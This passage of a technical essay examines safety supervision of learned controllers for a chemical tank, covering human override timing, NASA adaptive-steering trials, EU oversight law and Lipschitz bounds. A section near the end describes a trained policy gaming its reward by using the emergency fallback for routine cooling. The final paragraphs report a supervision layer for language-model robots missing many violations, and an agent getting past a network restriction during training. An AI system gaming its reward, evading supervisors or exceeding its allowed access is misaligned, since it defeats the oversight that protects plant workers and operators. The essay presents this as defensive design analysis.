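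Improvements to the plant need tests too. Luo and colleagues note that cleaning a heat exchanger immediately raises a chiller's efficiency. If cleaning the tank's cooling surfaces made each point of valve opening 30% more effective, the loop gain would rise by 30%, and a gain margin of 6 dB would fall to 3.7 dB.

There is little evidence that learned controllers can keep working after such changes without being retested. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same control model could remain in use after the distillation column was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after that shutdown. These accounts can both be true if the old model would still have worked but the companies chose to replace it. In that case, the long run that followed mostly tested the new version.

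## Human override

A learned controller that has passed every test stage runs the tank mostly by itself, but an operator must still be able to take control of the valve. People notice things that no rule covers, such as a strange smell or a delivery of the wrong material. But they are much slower than the rest of the supervisor, so engineers have to design the override as carefully as the fallback.

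### What an operator needs

An operator first has to notice that something is wrong, usually from an alarm, and then needs a correct picture of the plant. The tank's display should show both thermometers, the rate of warming, and whether the learned controller, the fallback or a person is controlling the valve. It should also show the valve's measured position. If the valve jams at 40% while the controller is commanding 100%, an operator who sees only the command would think the tank is getting full cooling. The pilot of the third X-15 seems to have misread his main instrument because he had forgotten which mode it was in.

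The operator's command also needs its own path to the valve. A switch wired directly to the valve and the feed still works when the learned controller's computer crashes. This path should bypass the limits meant for the learned controller. Under the tank's fourth and fifth rules, an operator who asked for 100% would get only 80%, and the valve would take a minute and a half to reach 80% from 35%.

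Manual mode should start from the valve's current position and ignore the learned controller completely. A valve left in one position doesn't respond to temperature changes, so the automatic handover at 86 °C should remain active in case the operator has to leave.

Controlling the tank by hand is also harder than it looks, because cooling takes three minutes to reach full effect. An operator who opens the valve another 10 points every half minute until the temperature starts to fall may have added 60 points by then, and the tank will overcool.

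### How much time the tank leaves

At the fastest recorded rise of 1.5 °C a minute, full cooling must start by 88 °C to keep the tank below 95 °C. If an alarm sounds at temperature *T*ₐ, the operator therefore has

$$t=\frac{88-T_a}{1.5}\ \text{minutes}$$

to notice it, understand it and open the valve. If the tank warms twice as fast and the further rise doubles too, cooling must start by 81.5 °C.

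| Alarm at | Time at the fastest recorded rise | Time at double that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 5 min 20 s | 30 s |
| 82 °C | 4 min | None |
| 86 °C | 1 min 20 s | None |

Suppose the operator takes 20 seconds to notice the alarm, a minute to compare the thermometers and 20 seconds to open the valve. After an alarm at 86 °C, the tank could peak at 95.5 °C. An alarm at 80 °C leaves enough time at the recorded rate but not at double that rate. Because 80 °C is the top of the normal range, this alarm would also sound often, and operators would start to ignore it. So the tank can't depend on a person to handle a cooling fault.

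Engineers should replace these invented response times with measurements from unannounced drills, and plan for the slowest response instead of the average. Even after 59 successful drills in a row, which would take more than a year at one drill a week, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 5%.

### Manual steering with an adaptive gain

An override can also fail because some of the automation is still running. NASA investigated this in the F/A-18 flights that tested the adaptive gain of the Space Launch System (SLS). Pilots also adapt, moving the stick further and faster when a vehicle responds weakly. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes two concerns about combining the pilot with the adaptive controller. The pilot and the controller would both be adjusting how strongly the same loop reacted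 to the same error, and the pilot's stick movements could contain the fast oscillations that the controller treats as a sign of instability.

Two NASA pilots steered the rocket-like aircraft by hand along 25 trajectories of about 70 seconds each. The pilot had to lower the nose at a steady 0.75° per second, guided by a needle that showed the error. Moving the stick one inch commanded 1° per second. The pilots flew each test case with the adaptive gain off and on, in either order, and rated the tendency to oscillate right afterward.

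| Simulated condition | Adaptive gain off | Adaptive gain on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | Pilots completed the task, with some oscillation | More effort in three of four attempts |
| Two steering failures, some time apart | About the same error as the autopilot | Larger error |
| Wind shear and two simultaneous steering failures | Loads stayed within limits | In one attempt, the gain swung between its limits |
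| Gain too high, sloshing fuel | Simulated loss of the rocket after 48 seconds | Pilot completed the trajectory |
| Gain too high, unstable bending | Bending limit exceeded | Bending limit exceeded much later |
| Gain too high, whole rocket unstable | Simulated loss of the rocket | Less aggressive steering, with the gain at its minimum |

The pilots said oscillation or other unwanted motion compromised the task, or worse, at about 80% of the test points. The adaptive gain slightly increased the tendency to oscillate in the first three conditions and greatly reduced it in the last three.

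The recorded signals show that the harmful interaction began when the spectral damper, which lowers the gain if it detects fast oscillation, reacted to moderately aggressive stick movements as if they were vibration of the rocket. As the gain fell, the rocket responded less, so the pilot pushed harder, and the gain fell again. In the wind-shear case, one pilot's first attempt drove the gain back and forth between 0.5 and 2.0. He rated it 5, which means divergent oscillation. He flew the case again without attempting tight control, and the gain behaved much as it did under the autopilot. The paper lists his rating for this attempt as 4, but the team's slides list it as 3.

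Manual steering never did better than the adaptive-gain autopilot. Hanson and colleagues advise against combining the two unless engineers change the design, for example by filtering fast movements out of the pilot's commands or making the stick stiffer when it moves quickly. Gentler flying helps, but they point out that pilots would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when people react more strongly.

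Only two pilots flew the trials, they selected the test cases themselves, and the steering mode was a prototype. The flights also simulated the ascent before booster separation, while the SLS requirement for manual steering applied afterwards. The ratings are therefore rough, but the recorded gains are good evidence for the mechanism.

In these trials, the pilot replaced only the guidance, and the PID controller with its adaptive gain still turned the pilot's commands into steering. Similarly, a tank operator who changes the target temperature leaves the controller running, and an adaptive gain could react badly to abrupt changes of target. An operator who sets the valve directly bypasses the whole controller. The supervisor should then freeze any adaptive gain so that the operator's movements do not alter it.

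### Practice

The pilots' ratings improved within a single flight. With no fault present and the adaptive gain off, one pilot rated the steering 5 on his first attempt and 3 on his last (lower is better). By the last attempt, he had stopped trying to correct every error. One of the NF-15B's pilots had improved similarly between flights. An operator in a real emergency gets only a first attempt, so someone who hasn't controlled the tank by hand for a year will probably do worse than in a recent drill.

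Learned controllers make human override harder because they take away operators' daily practice. If manual operation is still the fallback at the Japanese distillation column, the plant relies on a skill that its operators now seldom use. On the tank, each operator could control the valve by hand for an hour a month, with the automatic handover active. Some of these sessions should start at 78 or 79 °C with the tank warming, because operators learn little about the three-minute delay from holding a steady tank at 75 °C.

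### Who acts first

Having a person approve every action suits plants where decisions are at least tens of minutes apart and waiting for an answer is safe. The tank's controller makes 2,880 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 is unsafe, an operator would see one about every three and a half shifts, after thousands of good ones. Few people would still be checking carefully. Approval also needs a default for when nobody answers, and leaving the valve where it is would be a poor default if the tank is warming.

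Another option is to let the controller act while a person watches and can interrupt. This suits plants where harm develops much more slowly than the operator and the plant respond. It would work for deposits that build up on the tank's cooling surfaces over weeks, but not for a cooling fault at full feed. Operators also need to know that they may interrupt. During the distillation column trial, some telephoned to ask whether they were allowed to stop the controller, and in the tank such a call could use up all the time available to intervene.

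For faster plants, the automatic supervisor should act first and leave the restart to a person. When an aircraft is diving towards the ground or a robot is losing its balance, there is no time for a person to act first. The supervisor should also act first on the tank's cooling faults, although they take minutes. Once the fallback has taken over and the tank has cooled, the operator can look for the cause, which people do better than a simple rule, before returning the valve to the learned controller. However, a plant with frequent needless handovers will spend a lot of time waiting for someone to restart it.

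These arrangements can coexist in one plant. The tank's operator might approve a new target temperature, interrupt the learned controller if it wastes coolant, and decide on the restart after an automatic handover.

### Overriding a correct intervention

A person can also cancel a correct intervention, and this mistake is easy to make with the tank. After the fallback opens the valve fully at 86 °C, the temperature can keep rising for more than three minutes and reach about 93 °C. An operator watching this could conclude that the cooling had failed, or that the supervisor was reacting to a broken thermometer. Showing the expected peak next to the reading would help the operator see that 90 °C is still normal.

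Needless handovers make human override riskier. The tank's test criteria allowed one needless handover a month, and the tank has about six real cooling faults a year, so an operator who cancelled every handover would be right two times in three. A careful operator who cancelled only 5% of the handovers for real faults would still do so about once every three years. If a separate shutdown fails one time in a hundred, independently of the operator, the tank would overheat from this cause about once in 330 years. The shutdown no longer gives this protection if the operator can switch it off too.

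In the F/A-18 trials, taking over from the autopilot was right in one case and wrong in another. In the wind-shear case with the adaptive gain off, the autopilot exceeded the rocket's load limit but the pilots did not. In the sloshing case, also with the gain off, the autopilot kept the rocket stable, but the pilot's commands made the fuel slosh until the simulated rocket was lost. The pilot could not have told from the needle which case he was in.

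Removing the fallback from control too early could burst the tank, whereas keeping it in control too long only loses some production. So it makes sense to let the operator add protection at any time, for example by stopping the feed, but not close the valve or restart the feed until the temperature is below 79 °C. If both thermometers fail and show 90 °C indefinitely, somebody must be able to end the intervention, but the system can require a second person and an independent temperature measurement.

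### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
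- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement matters for the tank because a button that cut the power and let the cooling valve close would stop the controller without leaving the tank safe. The article sets no response times and requires no drills, so a system could have every listed feature and still leave the operator too little time to act.

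These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a controller that its owner retrains every month stays exempt may depend on what counts as a significant change.

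The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Under the amended Act, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A learned controller that only optimises performance and has no bearing on safety does not count. The tank's controller was built to save coolant, but it could overheat the tank if the supervisor also failed. Its owner would need legal advice on whether that makes it a safety component, which is only one of the conditions for a product's AI to be high-risk.

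The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, so it might apply to a tank with a motor-driven stirrer. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The control mode that a person selects must override every other mode except the emergency stop. Releasing the emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. A machine in automatic mode may restart without a person's approval if this creates no hazard. The law allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards, which suits a tank whose safety can't depend on how fast its operator reacts.

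The version that the Council of the European Union adopted also has rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must allow their safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, which supports blocking an operator from closing the tank's valve at 88 °C. Article 14 stresses the power to override, but it concerns the output of an AI system, so the block seems compatible with it as long as the block is a plain temperature rule. If the supervisor uses a learned safety filter, the filter could itself be a high-risk system that people must be able to override.

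A learned filter would also face stricter checks. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to ensure a safety function. A simple switching rule at 86 °C is not in that category.

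## Where comparisons between conventional and learned controllers fail

Engineers can bound an adaptive controller's gain, monitor the controller for oscillation and return the gain to a tested value. These protections rely on properties of adaptive controllers that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not have.

### A network has no single gain

A proportional loop with a gain of 3.2 points per degree applies that gain to every error, large or small. The relay test showed that the tank's loop would oscillate continuously at a gain of 6.4, so the gain could double before that happened. A learned policy has no single gain to compare with 6.4, because its slope, the change in valve command per degree, can vary with temperature. The slope might be 0 at 74 °C, 2 at 75 °C and 50 at 75.1 °C.

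Capping the policy's output does not cap this slope. Suppose the policy may move the valve only 5 points either side of 35%, and has learned to send 40% whenever the tank is above 75 °C and 30% whenever it is below. Every command is within the cap, but the policy acts as a relay. The temperature settles into an oscillation whose amplitude *a* satisfies 4 × 5/(π*a*) = 6.4, or about ±1 °C. The cap usefully limits the size of the oscillation, which would be ±3 °C if the policy could move the valve 15 points either side, but the valve still reverses every few minutes and wears out early.

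Learned policies drift towards switching between two positions. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues built a tracking task with no noise or complicated dynamics, in which the ideal action equals the remaining gap to the target. The algorithms they tried instead learned something close to a two-position switch, and their commands oscillated around the target.

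Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why. For a plant that responds in a straight line to a command *a* between −1 and 1, the best command at each moment maximises

$$H=r(s)-c(a)+p^{\top}\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big),$$

where *r* is the reward for the state, *c* is the cost of the command and *p* measures how much a small change in each state variable is worth. If commands cost nothing, *H* is a straight line in *a* and its highest point lies at one end of the range. A cost proportional to the size of the command gives full action one way, full action the other way or none. A cost that grows with the square of the command generally favours intermediate values. The tank's reward subtracted an amount for coolant used, which is close to proportional to the valve opening, so the theory favours a valve that is fully open or shut for much of the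 time.

Seyde and colleagues restricted four learning algorithms to the two extreme actions. On most of their simulated robot tasks, the restricted versions did about as well as the originals, which often chose extreme actions anyway. Penalising large actions made this less common but could also stop the algorithm from exploring enough to find a good policy.

### Lipschitz bounds and their cost

The closest substitute for a gain limit is a Lipschitz bound, a ceiling on the steepest slope that the policy has anywhere. A policy π has the bound *L* if

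$$\|\pi(x_1)-\pi(x_2)\|\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for every pair of measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the tank's policy reads only the temperature and *L* is 3.2, a sensor error of 0.5 °C changes the valve by at most 1.6 points, and the relay behaviour is impossible.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested such bounds on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. They compared ordinary networks with networks built from layers that guarantee a bound. Under ideal conditions both did about equally well, with scores of −153 for the ordinary network and −157 for one with a bound of 4. When the measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, only the bounded network could still hold the pendulum upright. Across ten random initialisations, looser bounds gave steadily less protection. A bound of 3 was too tight and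 harmed performance, because the best policy for this task contains sharp changes.

Delay is also the tank's main difficulty, so the result is encouraging, but engineers can't use the relay test's figure directly as the network's bound. Suppose the policy reads the last three temperatures. If all three rise by 1 °C, the input moves a distance of √3, and a bound of 3.2 permits the output to change by 5.5 points. That leaves a gain margin of only 1.3 dB. Limiting the change to 3.2 points would require *L* = 1.85. If the policy also reads the valve position, which has different units, the bound depends on how the engineers scale the inputs. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoid robots typically applied one bound in every direction.

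A single bound also has to suit every condition. With the valve at 35% at 75 °C and a slope of at most 3.2, the policy could not open the valve fully until 95.3 °C, just past the tank's limit. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes more generally that one global constant can rule out the best policy. This restriction is tolerable in the tank because the fallback handles the emergency, but it might not be on a plant where the learned controller must also handle emergencies.

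Loose estimates of a network's Lipschitz constant can also hurt performance. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large networks. The simplest workaround is to multiply the layers' bounds. Four layers with a bound of 2 each give 16, even if the steepest slope of the whole network is 3. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) warns that such products may substantially overestimate the true value. A designer who forces the product down to 3.2 can therefore end up with a sluggish controller. Barbara and colleagues saw this effect in the video game Pong, where two of the cruder constructions never produced a winning player with bounds of 20 or less, while a tighter construction improved robustness without losing performance.

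Even a correct bound on the policy does not prove that the loop is stable. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, calculate slope limits that do, for plants of the form

$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+g(x).$$

The method needs the matrices *A* and *B* and a description of the remainder *g*, and the linear part *A* must be stable by itself. A tank whose reaction speeds up as it warms may fail that condition, in which case engineers would first have to stabilise it with a PID loop and treat the learned policy as a correction. Without a model, keeping the Lipschitz bound below the relay test's limit is a sensible design rule, but it does not guarantee stability.

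A cheaper approach penalises abrupt behaviour during training. Mysore and colleagues maximise

$$J-\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|-\lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|,$$

where *J* is the usual objective, *s*ₜ and *s*ₜ₊₁ are successive states, and *s̄*ₜ is a slightly altered copy of the present state. The λ's set how much smoothness counts. They flew the result on a real four-rotor drone:

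| Controller | Tracking error | Current |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A |
| Earlier learned controller | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A |
| Learned with smoothness penalties | 9.28°/s | 4.86 A |

The penalties cut the current by almost 80% compared with the earlier learned controller but raised the tracking error by a similar proportion. The PID loop still tracked best. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) reports that the earlier controller was smooth in simulation, but that its motor signals oscillated in real flight and heated the motors. Engineers should therefore measure smoothness on the hardware.

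A penalty also doesn't guarantee a limit on how steep the policy can get. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, point out that one widely used penalty averages over the training data, so it keeps smoothing the policy where it is already smooth and doesn't smooth it enough where it is steepest. They give the steepest places more weight, and a four-legged robot trained this way walked more smoothly and coped better with sudden changes in target speed. But the penalty still applies only around states in the training data, so if the data stop at 83 °C, the policy's output could still change abruptly at 88 °C.

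The usual quick fix for a jittery conventional controller is to filter its output. Mysore and colleagues tried this with a neural network on their simple tracking task, using filters they had tuned on a PID controller. Two filters caused minor overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused complete loss of control. The network had been trained without a filter between its output and the plant. The tank's limit of 5 points per reading changes how the plant appears to respond in much the same way, so the limit should be active during training.

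### Warning before failure

A conventional loop near its stability limit usually rings, and each disturbance takes longer to die out. NASA's gain law for the Space Launch System relies on this warning, lowering the gain in response to fast oscillation. The warning can fail even in conventional control. Slack in the X-15's linkages hid it, and in the example of Rohrs and colleagues the output looked well controlled for a while before it diverged.

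A learned policy may fail without warning. If its training data end somewhere between 83 °C and 85 °C, good behaviour at 83 °C is little evidence of good behaviour at 85 °C. On the pendulum, Barbara and colleagues found boundaries where the ordinary network reversed its torque between neighbouring states. In Pong, an ordinary network lost when the image was altered almost imperceptibly to mislead it. These results are evidence that a policy's behaviour can change abruptly, but neither experiment tested for early signs of trouble, so they don't show how often such changes come without warning.

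The supervisor should therefore act on the tank's temperature rather than wait for oscillation. A rate limit also helps, because it makes the valve move gradually when the policy's output jumps. Suppose the policy sends 60% at 83.9 °C and 5% at 84.1 °C. With the limit of 5 points per reading, the valve takes 80 seconds to reach its lower limit of 20%. A tank warming at 1.5 °C a minute would pass 86 °C just before that, and the fallback would take over. The margin is smaller than this example suggests, though, because a tank may warm faster than any on record while its valve is closing. A novelty detector might give an earlier alarm if it responds before the policy takes a drastic action.

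One advantage of networks is that engineers can calculate their output at 92 °C without heating anything. Checking every tenth of a degree from 70 to 95 °C takes 251 calculations if the other inputs stay fixed. A complete scan is infeasible with ten inputs to vary, but a program can search for the steepest response it can find, as Barbara and colleagues did. The search gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound. If the two are far apart, the engineers still don't know the constant precisely.

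### A trusted state to return to

The Space Launch System's adaptive gain leaks back towards 1, the setting its engineers analysed before flight. The learned controller's 266,280 weights have no equivalent neutral setting, and moving them part of the way towards an older set can be worse than leaving them unchanged.

A tiny network shows how. Let *x* be the tank's temperature minus 75 °C, and let

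$$u=35+4\max(0,x)-2\max(0,-x).$$

The network has two units, one for a warm tank and one for a cool tank. A second network with the same units in the opposite order gives identical commands at every temperature. Averaging the two sets of weights makes each unit's input weight (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so both units switch off and the valve stays at 35% whatever the temperature. This is an extreme case, and a few training updates would not reorder the units, but it shows that the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave.

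Small changes can also matter in practice. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took trained policies for simulated walking and running robots, updated each with many different small batches of data, and measured the scores of the updated policies. On a two-legged walker, the standard deviation of these scores was 799 with the common algorithm PPO and 196 with a training method that penalised extreme outcomes. On another robot, the same penalty raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413.

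*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far random changes can move a policy's weights before half of 64 perturbed copies fail at their task. Policies trained by evolution strategies, which learn by testing random variations, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times larger than policies trained by PPO did, depending on how failure was defined. Engineers seem to have no standard safe distance to use as a bound on learned weights.

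The simplest replacement is a frozen copy of a version that passed its tests, which the supervisor restores in full or not at all. Another option is a nominal action. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023), smoothness penalties alone sometimes left a drone with excessive thrust, so the training also pushed each rotor's thrust towards the amount needed to hover, a quarter of the drone's weight. The tank's equivalent would be a 35% opening, but that opening is wrong at full feed with warm coolant.

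A better anchor for the tank is its PID loop, which adjusts to such changes:

$$u=u_{PID}+\lambda\,(u_{learned}-u_{PID}),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

If the conventional loop calculates 40% and the learned policy proposes 60%, giving the policy a weight λ of 0.25 produces an output of 45%. The supervisor can let λ decay towards zero, where the output comes only from the conventional loop, which engineers have tested. Engineers still need to test the controller at intermediate values of λ.

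### Behaviour between two tested conditions

In gain scheduling, engineers might tune a PID loop at half feed and at full feed, then interpolate the gains between those points. This doesn't prove that the loop will work at intermediate feeds if the plant is nonlinear, but engineers can calculate the gains at three-quarters feed and judge whether they are reasonable.

Two successful tests of a learned policy reveal much less about its behavior between the test points than they would for a conventional controller. Suppose the policy commands a 38% opening at 76 °C and 58% at 84 °C, and both work well. If its Lipschitz bound is 3.2 percentage points per °C, the command at 80 °C must lie between 45.2% and 50.8%. If the bound is 20, any opening from 0 to 100% is possible. A tight bound therefore helps engineers decide how far apart to space their tests. But it restricts only the command, so they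 still have to establish that about 48% is the right opening at 80 °C.

Smoothness can be undesirable when two different strategies work. For example, a push to the left or to the right may recover a pendulum, but a policy that blends the two produces no push at all. This may be why the tightest bound did harm in Barbara and colleagues' experiment. The same problem arises when a controller can pass an obstacle on either side.

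The pendulum policy could be mapped completely because two variables, angle and speed, describe the state. Industrial policies have too many inputs for that. Testing every combination of high and low values for ten measurements takes 1,024 tests, and the chiller controller's 50 measurements would take more than 10¹⁵. Engineers can instead record which conditions the tests covered and give the policy less control as the plant moves away from them. They can also use a program to search for hard cases, as the humanoid robot's developers did when they looked for pushes that would make it fall.

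### Policies that exploit gaps in their limits

An adaptive gain law follows its formula. It can defeat a limit by accident, as the MH-96 did when saturated signals hid the oscillation it was measuring, but it doesn't try alternatives to see which scores best. Reinforcement learning does, so training may find a gap in the supervisor if exploiting it raises the score.

Suppose the tank's reward subtracts 0.05 for each percentage point of valve opening at each reading and 1 for each reading above 80 °C, and the designer has switched off scoring while the fallback is in charge. Holding the tank at 75 °C with the valve at 35% incurs a penalty of 1.75 per reading. A policy could instead learn to keep the valve at its minimum of 20%. If the tank then warms at 0.5 °C a minute, it takes 132 readings to reach 86 °C, 72 of them above 80 °C. The penalty averages about 1.55 per reading, and the fallback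 then cools the tank with no penalty to the policy. Every rule works as written, but the policy uses the emergency system for normal cooling and the tank goes through a handover several times a day. Penalizing the policy for the fallback's coolant use, and subtracting another 100 for each handover, would make this strategy score worse than holding the tank at 75 °C.

The argument is stronger than the published evidence from physical control. The nearest case is Luo and colleagues' controller, which compensated for a mismatch between two thermometers by setting a chiller 2 °F above the supply pipe's limit. The pipe stayed within that limit, so it's a stretch to call this exploitation. But the controller had found the edge of the limit as the sensors measured it. If the pipe's own thermometer had read 2 °F too low, the same search would have let the water reach 47 °F unnoticed. Seyde and colleagues'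 policies also tended to use the full range of action their limits allowed, but neither study reported a controller evading its supervisor.

The risk arises mainly while the policy is trained with the supervisor in place, and again whenever it is retrained, because a policy that has stopped learning can't find new gaps. One sensible test is to train a second policy in a simulator and reward it only for getting the tank past 95 °C despite the supervisor. If it succeeds, the engineers have found a gap before the real controller does. A failure is evidence about the simulator, but perhaps weaker evidence about the real tank.

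Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, try to remove the gaps altogether. They prove in advance that a set of actions is safe for a model of the plant, then let the algorithm choose freely among those actions as it learns. After each step, a monitor checks whether the observed change fits the model. For a car with acceleration *A*, for example, the new speed after a time *t* must equal the old speed plus *At*. As long as the check passes, every action the policy may choose is safe, however well it searches.

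When the check fails, their method permits actions outside the verified set, on the grounds that the proof no longer applies. It can also reward the policy for returning to conditions that the model describes. Simplex would instead switch to a fallback. For a tank with a tested fallback, switching seems much safer, especially since a policy might score better by leaving the verified set.

### Supervising agents driven by language models

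*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this kind of supervision to robots whose plans come from a language model, and cites Simplex as a forerunner. The language model proposes an action by calling a "capability package", such as a routine for grasping an object. Each package declares its permissions, its risk, the environments it may run in and whether its effects are reversible. A separate layer checks these declarations, then allows, modifies or refuses the request, or refers it to a person. While the robot acts, the layer watches for excessive force or speed, entry into forbidden zones and people nearby, and it can stop the action or try to undo it.

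In 1,000 randomised trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It missed 38.7% of violations that arose during execution and 75% of those involving people nearby. These detection rates mostly reflect the set-up, because the simulated monitor detected each violation with a probability that the team chose. With that probability at its maximum setting, it detected 96.4%. Attempts to undo an action succeeded in 53.3% of cases.

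Whether the Simplex argument carries over to another system depends on whether that system, like the tank, has a measurable state, a limited set of actions and a fallback that leaves it safe.

A robot arm comes fairly close. Sensors report its position, speed and force, although people nearby are harder to detect. Capability packages limit what it can do. Stopping is often safe, but not if the arm is holding something over a person. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a real arm may be unable to return to a safe pose. They also concede that their scheme doesn't suit very fast control loops, or networks that turn camera images directly into movements. Such networks don't divide their behaviour into packages, so they suggest limiting speed and workspace instead.

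The analogy fits software agents, which carry out tasks on computers, less well. The relevant state includes files, accounts, messages and other people's systems, and no single reading like 86 °C separates safe from unsafe. A short list of approved tools does little to limit an agent's actions if it includes a web browser or a command line, which can do almost anything. Stopping is easier than on a chemical plant because a paused program doesn't heat up, but pausing won't recall an email or a payment, and it may leave a database half converted. The analogy works best for an agent that edits a copy of some files and has no outside connections, since deleting the copy is then a real fallback.

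Qin and colleagues would reply that supervision doesn't have to be perfect to be worth separating from the agent. Engineers can inspect the rules, test them and change them for a new site without retraining anything. Their comparisons support part of this. Methods that only checked plans beforehand intercepted as many unauthorised actions as theirs but detected none of the violations that arose later. Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks.

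That proof assumes that commands can reach the robot only through the checked channel, and this assumption is the weak point for software agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had got past a network restriction during training. A supervisor for such agents therefore needs limits that the agent's own commands can't bypass. Disconnecting the computer from the network is one such limit, but it prevents every task that needs a connection.
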